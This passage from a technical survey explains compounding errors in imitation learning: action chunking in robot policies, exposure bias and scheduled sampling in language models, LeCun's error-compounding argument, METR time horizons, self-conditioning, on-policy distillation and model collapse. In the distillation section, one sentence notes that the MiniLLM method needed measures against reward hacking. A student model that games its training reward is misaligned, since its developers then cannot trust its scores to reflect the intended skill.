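On Libero, a delay worked about as well as chunking or better, so the shorter horizon can't explain the improvement there. On Robomimic, a fixed delay achieved only part of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking also acts as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose separate mistakes partly cancel out. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, and the robot uses all these predictions in turn. The last column shows a test of this idea, in which one of the delays is picked at random at every step. This recovers most of the difference, but a gap of about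 three points remains on Square and Tool Hang. A real ensemble of separately trained networks did better than ordinary chunking on every task set and raised success on Transport to 41.5%.

Lazzati and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials of each method. The fixed delay again beat the ordinary policy but generally did worse than chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or better. All of these experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could not replace chunking. People may update their movements only 2 to 10 times a second, which would mean that many consecutive actions in demonstrations recorded at those rates belong to a single decision.

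### Experts with a memory

Old observations also helped predict the expert's actions. In the Libero demonstrations, the policy predicted a person's action best from what the camera had recorded ten steps earlier. For example, people opening a drawer paused when they reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy given only the current view has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so at each step it may either wait or move. The demonstrators were not *Markovian*, because their actions depended on more than the current state.

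Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, consider this the main reason for chunking. They trained Diffusion Policies to predict 15 actions from the latest two camera frames, and varied how many of them the robot carried out before looking again. The four simulated tasks were assembling furniture, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and working in a kitchen. Policies trained on human demonstrations had the highest success at an intermediate number of actions. When the demonstrations came from Markovian programs instead, success was highest if the robot looked again after every action, and fell almost steadily as chunks got longer.

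A program differs from a person in other ways too, and may be easier to imitate. For the furniture task, Zeng and colleagues therefore added human-like habits to the program, including waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up a table leg. Chunks of intermediate length then worked best again. Robots that made a new observation after every action often kept trying to align the leg until time ran out, because the two frames they saw didn't show how many attempts they had already made.

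They tested how much compounding error contributed by using two interventions that should reduce it. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, both should have moved the best setting much closer to observing after every action.

The first was more data. With only 100 demonstrations from the Markovian program, the best policy carried out four actions at a time. The advantage of doing so disappeared at 200 demonstrations, and further increases up to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly.

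The second was a version of HG-DAgger, starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations. A person reviewed failed episodes and marked when an intervention should have begun. The researchers then reset the simulation to that moment and recorded an expert correction. They did this separately for five chunk lengths, adding 40 corrections in each of three rounds. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for the Markovian expert and did not change noticeably for the expert with a memory.

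The corrections fixed missed insertions and poor screwing but not the endless aligning, which supports the memory explanation. However, the second experiment is an imperfect test of compounding error because the added corrections still contained behaviour that a policy with two frames can't interpret. They may have strengthened one cause of failure while reducing another. Both interventions also used only the furniture task.

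### Longer histories

Zeng and colleagues found that policies that saw more of the past needed chunks less in all four simulated tasks, as expected if short memory is the problem. On the furniture task with 200 human demonstrations, a policy that saw two frames did best with six actions at a time, while policies that saw 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the modified program, the best long-memory policy reached 93.2% success with fewer than four actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

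They also tested two delicate tasks with a pair of real robot arms, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag. Each setting had 20 trials:

| Frames seen | Actions before looking again | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

The improvement from the second row to the third is only three successes on the first task and one on the second, so it could easily be chance. The reversal is more convincing, because on both tasks longer chunks helped the two-frame policy and hurt the eight-frame policy.

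The two 2026 studies agree that human demonstrators rely on the past, that compounding error is real, and that a robot often doesn't need to carry out long chunks to perform well. They disagree about how much of chunking's benefit the expert's memory explains. Lazzati and colleagues compared the 90 Libero tasks and found little correlation between how much old observations helped predict the demonstrator's actions and how much chunking raised success. On several tasks, chunking helped a lot even though the current observation alone predicted those actions almost as well. Zeng and colleagues changed the expert directly, which gives better evidence of cause, but they tested fewer tasks.

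The amount of data may account for part of the difference. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues found that chunks helped with a Markovian expert when they had only 100 demonstrations. The amount of data may also explain why, according to Lazzati and colleagues, policies that see a long history usually perform very poorly. A longer history gives the policy more inputs, and so more chances to rely on a misleading one, as in causal confusion. Even with the larger datasets, increasing the history from 8 frames to 12 lowered success on both real tasks when the robot took a new observation after every two actions.

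One earlier result is still hard to reconcile with these findings. Zeng and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from long chunks on Tool Hang even with a deterministic, Markovian expert and a fully visible state. Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that the training set was too small, or that the expert's success rate of about 70% was to blame. Keeping only the successful runs selects actions partly by how the episode later turned out, which can make a Markovian expert's actions appear to depend on history.

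## Language models that continue their own text (2015–2026)

A language model can reproduce its expert's action exactly because it chooses from a finite list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), whereas a robot arm almost never does. Writing is a simple imitation task in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The experts are the people who wrote the training text. During training, the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, which is behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss. In use, the model's input includes the tokens it has already generated, and after a few hundred of them it may have written most of the text. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to contexts that people wrote.

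The expert is also harder to consult than a driving instructor, because nobody can ask the person who wrote an encyclopedia article how they would have continued after a false sentence they never wrote.

Developers often judge a language model by its *perplexity*, which rises with the average loss per token on human text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.9997 between the logarithm of perplexity and the average error per step. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure how errors compound, and neither does a cloned driver's held-out error. The same paper found that errors in generated text accumulated more than this average would predict, and it suggests the accumulation as a possible cause of the repetitive passages that GPT-2 (2019) often produced. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues mention an opposing view by He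 and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that the mismatch between training text and generated text may not be critical.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed letting the model practise on its own output:

1. Training starts with a probability ε_i close to 1, where i counts the updates so far.
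2. At each position in a training sentence, the program tosses a coin. With probability ε_i it gives the model the true previous token, and otherwise a token that the model has generated.
3. The model predicts the next token. The program computes the loss against the token at that position in the original sentence.
4. The program updates the model's weights, treating the generated tokens as fixed inputs.
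5. As training continues, ε_i falls, for example along the curve k/(k + exp(i/k)) for a chosen constant k.

The schedule resembles the expert's shrinking share of control in DAgger. Bengio and colleagues tried it on image captions, training on 75,000 photographs and scoring the captions by their overlap with human ones:

| Previous word given to the model in training | Overlap score (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|
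| Always the true word | 28.8 |
| True word or the model's own, on a schedule | 30.6 |
| True word or a random word, on a schedule | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own word | 11.2 |

Random words produced a small part of the gain, so some of the gain may come from noise of any kind. Training only on the model's own words failed because an untrained model produces contexts from which it can learn little. The method also made sentence parsing more accurate, but with only 40,000 training examples, Bengio and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or just reduced overfitting. They used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning competition.

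*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes how scheduled sampling has to generate tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it. This added little training time for the recurrent networks of 2015, which read one token at a time anyway, but it slows the transformers that replaced them, which normally train on all positions at once.

### A target that ignores the context

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) raised a more basic objection within months. Step 3 changes the context but keeps the old target. Suppose half the training texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". While working on "New York", the program replaces the first word with "Los", which the model has generated. The target is still "York", so the model learns to write "York" after "Los".

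If the program always inserts the model's own first word, that word carries no information about the target. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "York" and "Angeles" equal probability after both "New" and "Los". If the program inserts the model's word half the time, the best-fitting model still writes "Los York" or "New Angeles" in a quarter of its texts, however much data it is trained on.

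A training objective is *consistent* if a flexible enough model trained on it with unlimited data learns the true distribution. Huszár showed that scheduled sampling isn't consistent for sequences of two symbols. As ε_i approaches zero, the objective favours a model that learns which symbols are common at each position and ignores the symbols that came before. He speculated that the captioning entry did well partly because its training had stopped before reaching this point.

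The fixed target does no harm in handwriting recognition, because the image determines the next letter regardless of how the program read the previous one. In open-ended writing, the right continuation depends on the text so far, and the training data contain no correct continuation for the text the model has written.

### The (1 − e)^n argument

The best-known version of the worry about compounding comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In a 2023 talk, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

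P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, about 37% of 1,000-token answers and about 0.0045% of 10,000-token answers are correct. The calculation is the same as for the cloned driver that never returns to the road from the verge.

LeCun stated on his slide that the formula assumes independent errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun later called this a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two more assumptions, that e is the same at every position and that the model never recovers from an error.

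Independence matters because errors may cluster. Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong in a tenth of its answers, perhaps those on topics it handles poorly, and none wrong in the rest. Its average error rate is again 0.001, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers contain no errors.

The assumption that errors are irreversible matters even more. A model that writes "17 × 6 = 112", checks the result and changes it to 102 reaches the right answer despite producing a wrong token. Miranda suggests treating the text as either on track or off track, with a probability r of getting back on track at each step. In the long run, the text is then off track a fraction e/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 1%, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million. Miranda proposes checking which formula better fits the success rates of systems that use an automatic verifier, such as a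 program that rejects invalid steps in a proof and lets the model try again. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so its theory doesn't describe such systems.

A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that generated text may drift from the distribution of human text without becoming false or incoherent. For example, a long original story is unlike anything in the training data, but that alone doesn't make it bad.

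Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate. They divide tokens into a few *key* tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

and e_other approaches zero as context accumulates. The decline then depends on how k grows. Take e_key = 0.01, ignore the other tokens' errors, and let a 1,000-token answer have 90 key tokens, which gives a 40% chance of success. If k stops growing at 90, the chance is still 40% for an answer ten times as long. If k grows with the square root of n, it falls to about 6%.

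But as evidence for key tokens, Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, the number of key tokens, k, grows in proportion to the text's length, n. The chance of success then still decays exponentially, though more slowly, and is about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

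### How long a task models can finish

Even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on length, because e can fall. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, given an accuracy of p per step:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

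METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that the test tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

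These results count against the conclusion that such models are doomed on long tasks, but they don't show which assumption was wrong. METR's horizon would also double if errors were independent and fatal and their rate halved. The systems METR tests can run code and notice failures, so the horizon reflects recovery as well as accuracy, and hours of human work don't convert into a number of tokens. A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for many uses. By the formula above, a model that can complete 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 steps with 99% reliability.

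### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether accuracy per step stays constant during a long task, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. An update counts as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

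They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99%, this would have taken 69 turns. The accuracy of individual updates fell as the task went on.

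Accuracy may fall over many turns because models cope badly with long inputs. It may also fall because a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length does have an effect. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the record.

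Larger models mostly overcame the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues think this may be a side effect of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. When a model is trained to find the most likely continuation, a record full of wrong sums makes it more likely to produce another wrong sum.

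*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for such feedback, though without fitting it to data. Let q be the chance of an error at a step when everything before it is correct, and let each earlier error raise the chance by c:

q_t = q + c(q_1 + q_2 + … + q_(t−1)) = q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With c = 0.01, the error rate at step 100 is about 2.7 times the initial rate.

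Whether self-conditioning makes LeCun's formula too optimistic depends on what counts as success. Self-conditioning can't change the chance of an answer with no errors, because it begins only after the first error. It matters in tasks that allow mistakes to be repaired, because a model that follows its own mistakes is less likely to repair them.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this experiment. The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained to reason at length stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, an idea that goes back to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues for reducing exposure bias. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the record left out their reasoning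 from earlier turns. Other remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models merely instructed to think step by step still self-conditioned, and asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results and used up the available context. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning couldn't reliably add more than a handful, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were the leading systems of 2025, and their successors can probably handle more.

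Because adding numbers is unlike most real work, Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of language-model agents. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one, an agent on a simulated shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers admit that such judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat itself because it cannot find a better approach, and the two causes can be distinguished only by editing the agent's record, as in the addition task.

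### On-policy distillation

People can't label every token a language model writes, as DAgger would require, but another model can. *Distillation* trains a small model, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. In the older form, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for the tokens of a fixed set of texts, which is still offline imitation. Agarwal and colleagues had the student write the texts:

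1. The student receives a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher reads the answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

If p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and L is the length of the answer, the loss is the average over prompts x, and over answers y that the student writes, of

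(1/L) Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, y_1 … y_(n−1)) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_1 … y_(n−1)) )

Here D measures the difference between two distributions. In the basic version it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens v of p_T(v) log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)).

This avoids Huszár's objection because the target now depends on the context. If the student writes "Los", the teacher recommends "Angeles", regardless of what the original text said. Unlike DAgger, the method uses only recent answers instead of the whole collection, and its teacher supplies a full set of probabilities instead of a single action.

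Agarwal and colleagues also treat the student's answers as fixed when they compute the update, so the update doesn't reward the student for producing text on which the teacher is easy to match. They contrast this with MiniLLM, a method from the same year that optimises the student's choice of text and needs several extra measures, including some to counter reward hacking and bias in answer length.

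They tested the method with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. The students' average improvement was 2.1 times what older distillation methods achieved in summarising, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. In summarising, the smallest student did better with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than under ordinary distillation with all the articles and their summaries.

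The choice of D matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. The version above penalises the student for giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. A small student may therefore spread its probability too widely and generate text that the teacher never would. Swapping p_T and p_S makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens, which often improves quality but reduces variety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task.

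By 2025 developers were using the method on much stronger models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares two ways of continuing the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and brought the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and brought it to 74.4%. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the final answer is right, whereas the teacher model in distillation provides feedback on every token. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because distillation requires a stronger model that has already been trained.

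### Where the teacher fails

The student must be able to generate reasonably good text before the method can start. Agarwal and colleagues began with students already trained on examples written by humans or the teacher, for much the same reason that Bengio and colleagues didn't begin training with the model's own words. Both models must also run throughout training, because the student generates the text and the teacher scores it.

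A less obvious weakness is that the student's errors may make the teacher's labels less reliable. A driving instructor still knows the way back when the van has drifted towards the verge, but a language model that reads a student's faulty proof may be influenced by the fault. If the teacher self-conditions as the models in the addition task did, it will give a high probability to further errors, and the student will learn to make them. By 2026 researchers were studying the method's failures as a subject in itself, in papers such as *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026).

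A student that imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's faults. To counter this, Agarwal and colleagues combined the distillation loss with a reward for summaries that agree with the source article. The resulting student's summaries were more factually consistent than its teacher's.

A tool-using agent's wrong action can change its environment as well as its text. An agent that deletes a file or opens the wrong web page will see the consequences in its next input. Choudhury and Sodhi's *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies the corrective approach to agents in text games, online shopping and coding. The student acts, and a teacher with access to hidden information, such as an object's location in a game, corrects its steps. A student with 8 billion parameters outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o, which is a much stronger model.

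A teacher can also mislead a learner when it has information the learner lacks. For example, a teacher that knows which drawer holds the key goes straight to it and never shows how to search. Song and colleagues list this among the known failures of distilling an expert that sees more than the learner, and note that tasks that require gathering information need more demanding methods, including reinforcement learning.

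### Published text as training data

A slower loop also forms when people publish what a model writes and later models train on it. This resembles repeated retraining in performative prediction, except that the model itself supplies the new data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and the output of later models became increasingly distorted. They called this *model collapse*. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each round, their language models got only slightly worse.

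A small calculation shows why old data help so much. Suppose that a "model" is only an estimated average, and that each generation sees n new examples with a variance of 1. If every generation learns solely from examples generated by the last, each adds a sampling error with a variance of 1/n, and after k generations the total is k/n. Now suppose that all earlier data, including the original human data, stay in the training set. The new examples make up only 1/k of the set in generation k, so they add a variance of just 1/(k²n). The total can never exceed

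(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/(6n)

or about 1.64/n. With n = 100, the variance after 50 generations is 0.5 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of this kind for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and they saw the same contrast in experiments with small language models. The models got worse with each generation when generated text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. The result depends on training on the whole accumulated set, which grows with every generation. A developer who can train on only a fixed number of examples has to sample from that set, and the share of human text will keep shrinking unless the sampling favours it.
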